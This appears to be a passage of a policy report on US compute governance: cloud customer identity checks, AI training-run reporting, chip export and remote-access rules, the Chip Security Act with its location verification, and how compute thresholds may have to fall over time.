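American customers would have handed over the same details as foreigners, but providers would not have had to verify the Americans' details. Foreign resellers would have needed the same kind of programme, and a provider would have had 30 days to drop a reseller that did not run one. Commerce could also have barred accounts from a country or person linked to repeated attacks, for up to a year at a time. A provider with a strong programme for catching abuse could have applied to skip the identity checks.

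Under a separate AI duty, a provider would have had to report to Commerce within 15 days of learning that a foreign customer's contract could lead to the training of a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks. The report would have covered who the customer was, roughly how many operations the training would take, when it would start and finish, and which chips it would use. It would also have covered any thefts in the past four years and how the customer protected the model's weights. Commerce left the definition of a "large" model to a later notice, so companies had to comment on this duty without knowing whom it would affect.

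### The price of a check

Commerce reckoned that one identity check would take 20 minutes of a manager's time and cost $39. It put the total cost of the rule between about $271,000 and $172 million a year, mainly because it did not know whether the rule would cover 25 firms or 1,837. In the expensive case, each firm would check 1,000 new accounts a year:

1,837 firms × 1,000 accounts × $39 ≈ $72 million.

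Most of the remaining $100 million was for updating the programmes each year.

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents data centres, web hosts and similar companies, called these figures far too low. It cited a 2022 survey in which banks took 31 to 210 days to review a customer, and each review cost $500 to $4,500. At those prices, the same 1.8 million checks would cost $0.9 billion to $8.3 billion.

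The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. The survey came from Fenergo, a company that sells compliance software to banks, and a review that lasts months probably involves a corporation with a complicated structure, not someone renting a server with a credit card. Banking Exchange reported an average of $15 for checking a new bank customer, which is much closer to Commerce's figure.

Commerce's estimate of the number of checks looks weaker. Commerce assumed a thousand new foreign accounts a year per provider, which may be too many for a small reseller but is surely too few for the four large providers that dominate the market. A provider with a million new foreign customers a year would spend $39 million on checks even at Commerce's price. Commerce also could not estimate the value of the attacks the rule would prevent, so nobody could compare the rule's costs with its benefits.

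### Objections to the cloud proposal

The coalition objected mainly to the scope of the rules. It argued that a provider would have to identify every customer to find the foreign ones, since anyone on the internet may be foreign and a mistake could bring a fine or a criminal charge. It also thought the definition of a cloud service was vague enough to include blogging platforms and the private networks people use to protect their browsing. It wrote that Commerce should not require everyone to "get a license to use the Internet". The text supports much of this complaint. It explicitly required providers to collect details from all customers, and the fear of penalties would have pushed cautious firms to verify Americans as well.

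The Consumer Choice Center's *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024) focused mainly on privacy. The group warned that thousands of firms would hold names, card numbers and internet addresses that hackers would want to steal. It also argued that handing customer information to the government without a court order or suspicion of a crime violates the Fourth Amendment. *United States v. Miller*, the 1976 bank-records case, is an obstacle to the constitutional claim, although in 2018 the Supreme Court refused to extend that reasoning to long records of a phone's location. The warning about theft is harder to answer, because requiring providers to collect this data creates the risk that they will lose it.

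Voci (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, stressed cost, saying that small providers would have to set up whole compliance teams. Voci also said that European regulators already distrusted American cloud firms over government access to data, and that foreign customers might leave. The US-China Business Council's *USCBC Comments on Bureau of Industry and Security* named Huawei and Alibaba as the likely winners, describing them as the largest providers after the American ones.

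All three business groups also doubted that the checks would work. Skilled hackers lie about who they are or take over an honest customer's account. The coalition quoted the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, which advises the president and had written in a 2023 report that identity checks would be unlikely to reduce the abuse and might annoy allies. The committee consists of industry executives, so its view carries less weight than a disinterested panel's, but it had studied this order.

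Supporters wanted customer checks mainly to help investigators after an attack. Court orders to foreign resellers often produced nothing useful because the resellers did not know their own customers. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024), the bureau's head, Alan Estevez, said the rule would put foreign hackers "on notice". The bureau pointed out that other industries already had such rules. Commerce received 21 comments on an early outline in 2021 and reported that commenters generally favoured verifying all new customers. The Motion Picture Association, whose members want to find the people behind pirate sites, was among those who argued for a wide definition that included web hosting.

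Voci objected to the comparison with other industries, noting that banks follow international standards for identity checks, while foreign cloud firms generally don't check identities. A customer who dislikes the questions therefore has few alternatives among banks, but can rent from a cloud firm in another country within minutes.

### Hackers and AI developers as customers

The objections about effectiveness apply much better to hackers than to AI developers. Voci cited a security company's finding that in 2023 intruders took 62 minutes on average to spread from the first machine they broke into, so a report due in 15 days would come too late to stop them. A large training run, however, takes weeks or months on thousands of chips, and the customer usually negotiates a contract worth many millions of dollars, which would be hard to do with a stolen payment card. Reporting rules for such runs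 would also affect few customers.

The US-China Business Council raised a more serious difficulty with the AI reports. Cloud providers generally cannot see what their customers compute, because customers would not trust them with secrets otherwise, so providers cannot judge whether a model might help with cyberattacks. They do know how many chips each customer rented and for how long, so they could have reported rentals above a set number of chip-hours using only facts they already had. A duty to report those rentals would also have covered customers running a finished model rather than training one.

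The council added that the Stored Communications Act forbids cloud firms from disclosing customer records without legal process. Commerce could not have waived that law by regulation, so if the council was right, Congress would have had to act first.

Several commenters proposed narrower designs. The Chamber suggested checking only customers from countries of concern, or at least exempting allies, and asked Commerce to write separate rules for hacking and AI. The coalition wanted providers to be able to rely on a customer's own statement about its model. Separate rules would have helped most, because the proposal combined a duty that concerned a few large customers with one that affected every user of an American server. That combination turned both firms and the public against it, as had happened with the bank proposal that regulators withdrew in 1999.

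### Quarterly reports from AI developers

Commerce turned to domestic AI companies in September 2024. Under the proposal in the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an American company would have notified BIS every quarter if it was doing either of two things or planned to within six months:

- training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations;
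- acquiring a cluster of chips that could in theory perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second, with connections faster than 300 gigabits a second.

BIS would then have sent questions about the training, the security of the weights and the results of safety tests, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. A company that stopped such work would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row.

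The two limits fit together. A cluster at the threshold would need

10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days,

to complete a reportable training run at full speed, and about a month at a more realistic 40 per cent of it. Such a cluster would contain roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, counting 16-bit arithmetic. BIS could therefore learn of a large cluster before its owner used it for a large model.

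The AI training rule would have been a far lighter burden than the cloud rule. BIS expected between zero and 15 companies to qualify, all of them rich, and estimated that reporting would take the whole group 5,000 hours a year. If there were 15, each would spend about 333 hours, or roughly two months of one employee's time. Ordinary users would not have had to identify themselves.

BIS based its proposal on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president gather information about the industries that supply national defence. It had already used the act in January 2024 to send AI developers a compulsory survey. The act also lets the government inspect a company's premises and take sworn testimony, but BIS proposed only written questions and promised to keep the answers confidential. It argued that the armed forces would depend on these models and needed to know whether they were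 safe. That connection to defence is plausible, although Congress wrote the law with factories and stockpiles in mind.

Some supporters wanted the rules to go further. Writing for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, Chaudhry (2024) asked in *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* for fuller reports on safety tests, a register of large collections of chips and a confidential channel for workers at AI companies. This channel resembles Melman's plan to have weapons workers write to an inspectorate, but it would cover a few companies instead of a whole population.

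Neither proposal had become a final rule when Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025. He revoked Biden's AI order the same day, as the Republican platform had promised. This removed the instruction behind the quarterly reports and the AI training part of the cloud proposal. Trump's own 2021 order remained, so Commerce could still have finished the identity check requirements, but it has apparently not completed either rule since. The Defense Production Act also remains, and a later president could use it to ask the same questions.

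The quarterly reporting requirement was dropped before companies had to file anything, so there was very little evidence of whether the reports would reveal dangers or waste people's time. The requirement was politically weak because it depended on one president's order and because the few companies involved had no reason to fight for a duty to report on themselves.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

A week before Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued its broadest chip regulation, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have extended licensing for advanced chips to the whole world and sorted countries into tiers. Close partners such as Japan, Germany and Britain would have faced few restrictions, most other countries would have received national allocations, and China would have remained shut out.

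The rule measured chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its score is

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800.

Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* describes an exception for small orders, capped at 26.9 million TPP, or about 1,700 H200s, per buyer per year.

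For certain shipments, the rule also required a buyer in a partner country to promise not to transfer the chips outside the partner group. JD Supra notes that this promise covered selling cloud access to the chips. For orders above 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H200s, BIS had to receive the promise before the first shipment. According to Faegre Drinker (2025), BIS added a control on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

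In May 2025, after protests from industry and from allied and partner governments, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS formally rescinded most of the rule 18 months later, and in the meantime companies were unsure which parts still applied.

In January 2026 the Trump administration relaxed the older controls on China too. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) has officials consider some sales to China case by case. It sets the limit at 21,000 TPP and names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips below it. Licences require know-your-customer checks to prevent unauthorised remote access, so cloud identity checks returned as a condition that companies accept to make a sale.

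### Renting a chip instead of buying it

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced American chip could often rent one in another country. BIS had concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

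A new rule narrowed this gap on 19 November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The same applies to companies whose ultimate parent is based there. The number of chips this allows depends on the model:

| Chip | TPP of one chip | Chips needed to pass 12 million |
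|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | about 760 |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | about 575 |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | about 335 |

These are small numbers. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second per chip, 760 H200s would need more than ten years for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. The limit is over a hundred times lower than the one BIS proposed for American clusters in 2024. The difference makes sense because BIS wanted information about American clusters, whereas it wants to deny Chinese companies computing power, and even 760 chips can train a smaller model or run a finished one for many users.

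Applying the rule requires knowing who a data centre's customers are. The rule defines "knowledge" as broadly as other export rules do, so a supplier will want assurances from the data centre. The threshold appears to count all covered customers together. Ten Chinese companies renting 80 H200s each would exceed it, so a data centre cannot question only its largest clients. Linked data centres that share work also count as one. The rule should affect few people who rent a server for a website or a small business, because the covered chips are specialised and expensive.

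A Chinese company might still conceal its identity by using a firm registered elsewhere. If that firm were an American shell company, the federal ownership register would no longer show who owned it.

The rule also applies to chips that cross a border or change use abroad, so it seems not to cover a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States. The 2024 proposal would have required identity checks and training reports in that case.

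Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or risk restrictions on future supplies. The rule also adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because chips sent there might be diverted. American-owned buyers in those countries are exempt if the supplier reports the transaction. A Singaporean firm may therefore need a licence for chips that an American competitor in Singapore can receive without one. Governments in these countries have reason to resent this, much as states without nuclear weapons resented the exemptions for nuclear-armed states.

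How the rule was made may also hurt its standing. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security [BIS], 2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen another agency write a BIS rule. Companies may comment until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule took effect. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's assertions about past deals contestable. Data centre operators that relied on the old advice could reasonably feel that officials had changed the rules after the fact.

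### Do duties aimed at foreign rivals last longer?

Foreign companies cannot vote in American elections, and a politician who eases a burden on a Chinese firm risks looking weak. Duties aimed at foreign rivals should therefore outlast duties on domestic users. The computing rules support this only in part:

| Measure | Who bore the burden | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Chip controls of October 2022 | Chinese buyers and their suppliers | In force, relaxed for some chips in 2026 |
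| Cloud identity checks, proposed January 2024 | American providers and all their customers | Not final when Biden left office |
| Reports on foreign training runs, proposed January 2024 | American providers and foreign customers | Lost their basis in January 2025 |
| Quarterly reports, proposed September 2024 | Up to 15 American companies | Lost their basis in January 2025 |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Buyers in most countries, including allies | Abandoned in May 2025 |
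| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Data centres serving Chinese companies | In force for less than three weeks by early December |

A change of president can't explain the whole pattern, because Biden's officials wrote the first five measures and only the controls on China still worked after Trump returned. Other cases fit the same pattern. The ownership register now covers only foreign companies, and Section 702 has lasted more than a decade longer than the bulk collection of Americans' phone records.

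But two of the failed measures were aimed abroad. Reporting on foreign training runs ended along with domestic reporting because both depended on the same order. The Diffusion Rule, which mostly affected foreign buyers, lasted four months. Those buyers could not vote in the United States, but they included friendly governments that could complain in Washington, and the American chip makers that stood to lose sales had lobbyists. The same interests may help explain why the controls on China loosened in January 2026.

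Domestic reporting duties can also last. Banks have reported their customers' cash transactions for more than fifty years under an act of Congress, whereas the AI reporting requirement never got beyond a proposal under an executive order. A rule's age also matters. By January 2025 the chip controls had been in force for over two years, so companies had reorganised their sales around them, but nobody had yet adapted to the Diffusion Rule.

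Congress has made it easier to impose rules directed abroad by exempting export controls from the usual requirement to invite comments before a rule takes effect. Opponents of the cloud proposal had three months to organise before anyone had to obey it, while the data centres in Singapore and Malaysia learned of their new duties in the week those duties began.

The cases are few and differ in many ways, so they best support a narrower hypothesis, that a duty lasts longer when the people it burdens have no allies in the country that imposes it. The November rule offers a test. If the narrower hypothesis is right, the limits on service to Chinese companies should outlast the licence requirements for Singapore, Brazil and the other three countries, whose governments and American suppliers can press for exemptions.

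## Checks built into chips

Export rules rely heavily on what buyers and data centres tell American suppliers, so some legislators want the chips themselves to provide evidence. The owner of such a chip has to trust that it does what its makers say and nothing more. American officials failed to win that trust in the 1990s for a chip that encrypted telephone calls.

### The Clipper chip

The Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip in April 1993. The National Security Agency had designed it to scramble calls so that eavesdroppers could not follow them, but police with a wiretap order could still listen. The method was key escrow, in which someone other than the user holds a copy of the key:

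1. The makers gave each chip its own secret key, split in two. The Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST, held one half and a Treasury office held the other.
2. For each call, the two telephones agreed on a temporary key to scramble the conversation.
3. The chip sent a block of data along with the call. The block contained the temporary key, locked with the chip's own key, as well as the chip's serial number and a 16-bit checksum.
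4. Police read the serial number, obtained both halves of that chip's key and used them to recover the temporary key.

To stop users from leaving out the block, the receiving chip would not unscramble a call unless the checksum was correct. Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994) that the checksum was too short. It had only 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible values, so a user could try random blocks until one passed. On the prototype card he tested, each attempt took about 38 milliseconds, and the average search took

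65,536 × 0.038 seconds ≈ 2,490 seconds, or about 42 minutes.

The receiving chip would accept the forged block, but the police would find no usable key in it. The delay was too long for most phone calls but tolerable for files and messages. A careful criminal could therefore escape the wiretap, while the government still held the keys of everyone who used the chip as intended.

The public had turned against the chip before Blaze published his finding. NIST received more than 300 comments on the proposed standard, and only two were in favour. In a Time/CNN poll of 1,000 Americans in March 1994, two-thirds thought the privacy of phone calls mattered more than the police's ability to tap them. After the pollsters described the Clipper chip, 80 per cent opposed it. Many of them had probably never heard of it before, so they were giving a first reaction.

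The government adopted the standard in February 1994 but made it voluntary, and few people outside government bought the telephones. Foreign customers had little reason to want a phone whose keys the U.S. government held, and free encryption software was available without key escrow. In July 1994 Vice President Gore promised to look at alternatives, including private key holders, and by 1996 the project was effectively over. Blaze's discovery embarrassed the project's defenders, but a longer checksum would not have resolved the main objection, which was to who held the keys.

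### How a signal's travel time limits a chip's location

Location verification asks for much less than Clipper did, because it need not expose what the owner is doing. In the most promising version, a trusted server called a landmark sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a limit:

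maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2.

Light travels through glass fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second. If a landmark in Singapore receives a reply after 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most

200,000 × 0.004 ÷ 2 = 400 kilometres away.

Even if the reply travelled by radio at the full speed of light, the chip could be no more than 600 kilometres from Singapore. It therefore cannot be in Shenzhen, in southern China, which is about 2,600 kilometres away. A reply from there through fibre would take at least 26 milliseconds.

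A slow reply proves much less than a fast one, because an owner can delay a signal but can't speed it up. A reply after 30 milliseconds could come from Shenzhen or from a congested network in Singapore. A missing reply could mean that a chip was smuggled and kept off the internet, or that it is broken. If smugglers extract the secret key from a chip, another computer near the landmark can answer in its place.

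*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, judged signal timing and physical inspections the most feasible ways to track chips. It found satellite positioning, video inspections and inventory software less secure. Tavenner writes in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that the researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing. The researchers still recommend inspections for following up leads, and they warn that signal timing also has serious limitations.

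One limit of location verification is its precision. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites CSET's estimate that it is accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not one data centre from its neighbour. Even a correct location doesn't show who is renting the chip, which is the subject of the remote-access rule of November 2026.

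The method could still help a great deal in detecting smuggling. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Investigators now depend mostly on tips, trade data and occasional visits, so even an imperfect list of missing chips would show them where to look.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act on 9 May 2025, and a bipartisan group of four representatives introduced a House version six days later (AI Frontiers, *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, 2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised text 42–0 in March 2026 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*).

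Representative Bill Huizenga offered a version for the annual defence bill in June, the *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026). It would require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reveal illegal diversion. Despite the name, the mechanism need not be in the chip. The Commerce Secretary could accept:

- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination;
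- periodic attestations that all the chips are accounted for, from an American-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another organisation the Secretary considers reliable;
- location checks that time signals from a trusted landmark.

These options would burden some buyers more than others. An American cloud company with a data centre in Malaysia could vouch for its own chips if it kept them under continuous control, while a Malaysian competitor would first have to persuade the Secretary that it was reliable. The rules would not apply to chips inside the United States.

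Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" audits need not be random or unannounced, so a smuggler might know when to put the chips back. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the disappearance of the cylinders in Syria supports the point.

| Time after enactment | Requirement in the June 2026 version |
|---|---|
| 210 days | Commerce reports to Congress on possible methods |
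| 270 days | Commerce proposes rules |
| 1 year | Commerce issues final rules, and exported chips need a security mechanism |
| 2 years | Commerce completes its first study of stronger methods |
| About 4 years | Commerce may have required stronger methods, if it finds them appropriate |

Rehman notes that the 2025 bill allowed only 180 days for the basic mechanism. If the act becomes law this December, that requirement could now take effect as late as December 2027, and stronger ones as late as about the end of 2030.

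The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's version of the act would cost the government only $12 million through 2031 and require ten more staff. Ten people could not inspect many data centres, so Commerce would have to rely on companies' own reports or on automatic checks.

In early December 2026, the act looked likely to pass. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to attach it and two other chip bills to the defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval the sponsors needed and that the text was due within days. That text may differ in its details from the June version.

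Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) quoted lawmakers and advocates who said the chip act had become more likely to pass after news of a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a suspected Chinese intelligence agent. The Corporate Transparency Act also passed as part of a defence bill, but the Treasury later exempted most of the companies it covered. The chip act may last longer, because its committee approved it unanimously and most of its burden falls abroad.

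### Whether the technology is ready

The Semiconductor Industry Association, Nvidia's trade association, opposes the act. In March 2026 it called the proposed mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" (SIA 2026). In a joint letter, CCIA and other trade associations asked Congress to have government and industry engineers evaluate the technology before requiring it.

Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia was more confident in private. He told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that when he discussed the technical side with Nvidia's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm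 Foster's account.

Foster has a stake in the matter, but other evidence makes his account plausible. Two people familiar with Google's operations told Reuters that the company was already tracking the AI chips in its own data centres in 2025. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns on AI safety and supports the act, says working prototypes exist on Nvidia's H100 chips.

Nvidia has also begun tracking chips itself. On 30 November 2026 it said that it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, but it gave no start date. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the software covers more than 100,000 chips and uses server data and signal delays to assess whether the chips are where they should be.

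Foster and the association may both be right, because they may have different tests in mind. An engineer can easily make a chip answer a signal, but it is much harder to prevent faked answers when smugglers own the hardware and may have a government's help. The June version sets a modest standard, since it calls for "feasible and appropriate" techniques and doesn't require hardware changes. Commerce could probably meet that standard within a year, but a system that defeats a determined state may take much longer.

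### China's summons of Nvidia

The proposal affected trust in American chips before it became law. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in its H20 chip, meaning hidden ways for an outsider to access or control a device. The United States had just agreed to let Nvidia resume selling the H20 in China. The regulator cited American lawmakers who wanted trackers in exported chips, and said American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature. It published no evidence of a backdoor.

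Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, spyware or kill switches, which let someone disable a device remotely. On 5 August it published a statement by its chief security officer, David Reber, titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* Reber argued that hackers would find and exploit any such feature, and he cited the Clipper chip as a warning. He accepted tools like those that find or wipe a lost phone, because they are optional software under the user's control.

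China had commercial reasons to raise the alarm, since it wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips. Its officials discouraged purchases of the H20 in the following weeks. But a buyer can't easily prove that a chip with tens of billions of transistors has no hidden function. A public debate in Washington about adding one made the suspicion easier to believe.

Nvidia has since moved away from Reber's standard with Fleet Intelligence. It introduced the software as optional in December 2025, and within a year made it compulsory for some customers. Faisal notes that the software can also track chips for US government audits. Foreign customers can no longer count on tracking being optional, though the software is not a backdoor.

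### Reporting, recording and disabling

Chip-based controls can have three functions, and each exposes the owner to a different harm.

| Function | Purpose | Main risk to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting a location | Finding smuggled chips | A foreign government learns where computing power is |
| Recording use | Showing how much a chip has computed, for workload verification | Outsiders learn about research or customers |
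| Limiting or disabling a chip | Making smuggled chips useless | Someone else can stop a business or public service |

Owners have good reason to object most strongly to checks that can disable chips, because a mistake could then stop their work rather than just require an explanation. If a check wrongly flags one chip in 1,000 each year, a data centre with 10,000 chips would get ten false alarms a year. If the system only reports locations, the centre's managers have to answer ten enquiries. If it also disables chips, ten chips stop working, and each failure can interrupt a training run that depends on thousands of them.

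A foreign government whose hospitals and tax offices run on American chips also worries that Washington could use a kill switch to threaten them in an unrelated dispute. A location report gives Washington information, which does less immediate harm.

American legislators seem to expect such resistance. The June version states that nothing in it directs the Secretary to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing stops a device from working outside a permitted area.) Foster's original 2025 plan would also have stopped unlicensed chips from booting, according to Tech.co's *New Bipartisan Bill Takes Aim at Nvidia Chip Smuggling*. The bill that passed its committee unanimously had no such requirement. Foster now plans a separate bill that would require advanced chips to have a verified licence before they could connect, and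 the reception of that bill will be a better test of resistance to such controls.

But acceptance can collapse before anyone proposes to disable a device. The Clipper chip didn't shut down anyone's telephone, yet four in five Americans opposed it once they heard what it was. The chip industry fought a bill about chip location, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law argues that location checks alone would give attackers new ways into the systems that chips run. When the defence bill took up the three chip measures in July 2026, Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

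People also accept some devices that others can disable. Millions own phones that a thief cannot use because the maker will not activate them without the owner's password. The owner chooses the lock and benefits from it. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* similarly distinguishes between companies tracking chips for their own reasons and a government ordering them to do so.

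Reporting a chip's location and shutting it down are also hard to keep separate. A maker that can update a chip's software might require a location report before the chip will run. The June version does not require kill switches, but it lets makers add them and tells Commerce to study ways of preventing "unauthorized use". An owner who fears a shutdown may therefore reject a tool that only reports a location.

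No poll has compared support for the three functions, so the evidence that support falls sharply at disabling is indirect. It is strongest for foreign buyers, who would lose the most and have no vote on how Washington used the power. Everyone else probably cares more about who controls a function than about what it does.

### Open designs and joint control

An open design would let buyers examine what a chip reports. The secrecy around Clipper shows the value of this. In 1993 the government let five outside experts study the chip's secret cipher, and they found no serious weakness. The next year Blaze found a flaw in the checksum, which their report had not covered. Nvidia has promised to publish the code that Fleet Intelligence customers install, which should let them check what it sends.

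Outsiders cannot use published code to confirm that a chip matches its published design, or to learn what the next update will contain. Publishing the code also would not have saved Clipper, because the public already knew that the government held the keys, which was the most unpopular thing about it.

Joint control addresses that objection more directly, but only if the parties are independent. Clipper's two key holders both belonged to the executive branch, so splitting the keys offered little protection against the government. CSET suggests that a trusted third party run the landmarks and the servers that receive reports. The Bureau of Industry and Security would certify that party, which may satisfy a buyer in Germany but probably not one in China.

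Two governments could also share control over disabling chips. From 1959 to 1963, Britain hosted American Thor nuclear missiles that could be launched only if a British officer and an American officer each turned a key. If disabling a chip likewise required both governments' consent, the owner's government could block an unfair shutdown, but it could also protect an owner who was cheating. If chips ran only while both governments kept renewing a permit, either government could stop them alone. Owners would accept requiring joint consent to disable chips far more readily, but it would be weaker against a government that was itself breaking the rules.

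The Chip Security Act offers other countries neither arrangement. It supports export controls meant to deny China chips, so China would gain nothing by cooperating with the checks. China might see more value in a system that also reported the location of American chips to a joint body, because it would then learn something in return.

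## How the number of people under inspection can grow over time

Checks on chips, like reports on training runs, would start with few people. BIS expected its 2024 reporting rule, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, to cover at most 15 companies. The number could still grow without any legislator wanting it to, for the following reasons:

1. A limit on compute first affects only the few firms that can afford the largest training runs.
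2. Researchers keep finding more efficient methods, so the same capability takes less compute each year.
3. A limit meant to keep a dangerous capability out of reach therefore has to fall.
4. As it falls, it reaches smaller companies, then universities, and finally people with a computer at home.
5. The more people a check reaches, the fewer accept it.

If all five steps hold, governments eventually have to choose between a limit that no longer works and one that people no longer support. People who propose such limits are familiar with the third step. *Taking control* (2023), a plan for a moratorium on the most powerful AI, proposed that an international body update the threshold as techniques improved. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites the researchers Heim and Koessler, who would revise thresholds as often as every couple of months.

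### From a data centre to a single chip

If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a limit of 10²⁶ operations has to fall within ten years to

10²⁶ ÷ 3¹⁰ ≈ 1.7 × 10²¹ operations.

One chip performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second can do that much computation in about 49 days. Such a chip cost about $31,000 in 2025, based on prices in Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, so a small business could afford one.

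The result depends heavily on how fast the compute needed for a given level of ability falls. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six times a year. An older estimate, listed in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), has the compute halving every 8.4 months, or falling about 2.7 times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses more recent models. It places 179 models on a single scale of ability, uses three families of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much ability extra compute adds, and attributes the rest of the progress to better methods. Its central estimate is a sixfold fall each year, with a range from no fall to fiftyfold. The estimate is ninefold when it follows the models with the most efficient methods instead of the most capable ones.

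| Yearly fall in compute needed | Limit after ten years | Time on one chip |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 9.8 × 10²² | 7.7 years |
| 2.7 times | 5.0 × 10²¹ | 145 days |
| 3 times | 1.7 × 10²¹ | 49 days |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10¹⁸ | 69 minutes |
| 9 times | 2.9 × 10¹⁶ | 72 seconds |

The last two rows are hard to believe. With 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations, a developer could train a model of 100 million parameters on fewer than 3 billion tokens, and a model that small could hardly store the information a frontier model does. The fall must slow eventually, though nobody knows when.

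There is some evidence for why it would slow. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues retrained small models with old and new methods. An earlier study had found that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, but at small scales Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a hundredfold gain. Most of the difference came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over its predecessor grows with the amount of compute. A hundredfold gain over eleven years is about 1.5 times a year. At that rate the limit would still be 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations after ten years, and one chip would need 120 years to reach it.

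The compute needed may therefore fall quickly while it is large and more slowly once it is small. Ho and colleagues also suspect that the rate depends on scale, but they lacked the data to test this. The small-scale experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters and covered methods only up to 2023, so they are weak evidence about the next ten years.

A limit can also reach more people even if efficiency doesn't improve. Barnett points out in *The Closing Window* (2026) that a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may run on just a few. The files of the leading open models take up about a terabyte and fit on an ordinary external drive. If a developer released a model dangerous enough to need controlling, governments would immediately have to watch everyone with a few suitable chips.

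### Does the limit have to fall?

The third step assumes that the danger begins at a fixed level of ability. That is plausible for a model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, since such a model becomes more dangerous as it gets cheaper. But many rules target the most capable models at any given time, whose abilities are the least understood, and those may stay expensive. The compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If the best new methods also work better at large scale, frontier training will remain limited to a few rich firms. A reporting threshold that rises with the frontier could then keep covering about 15 companies.

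Better defences would also let regulators raise a threshold. Once software companies have used strong models to find and fix flaws in their software, an older model is less useful to a hacker. Defences against disease take longer, because a vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and given to people.

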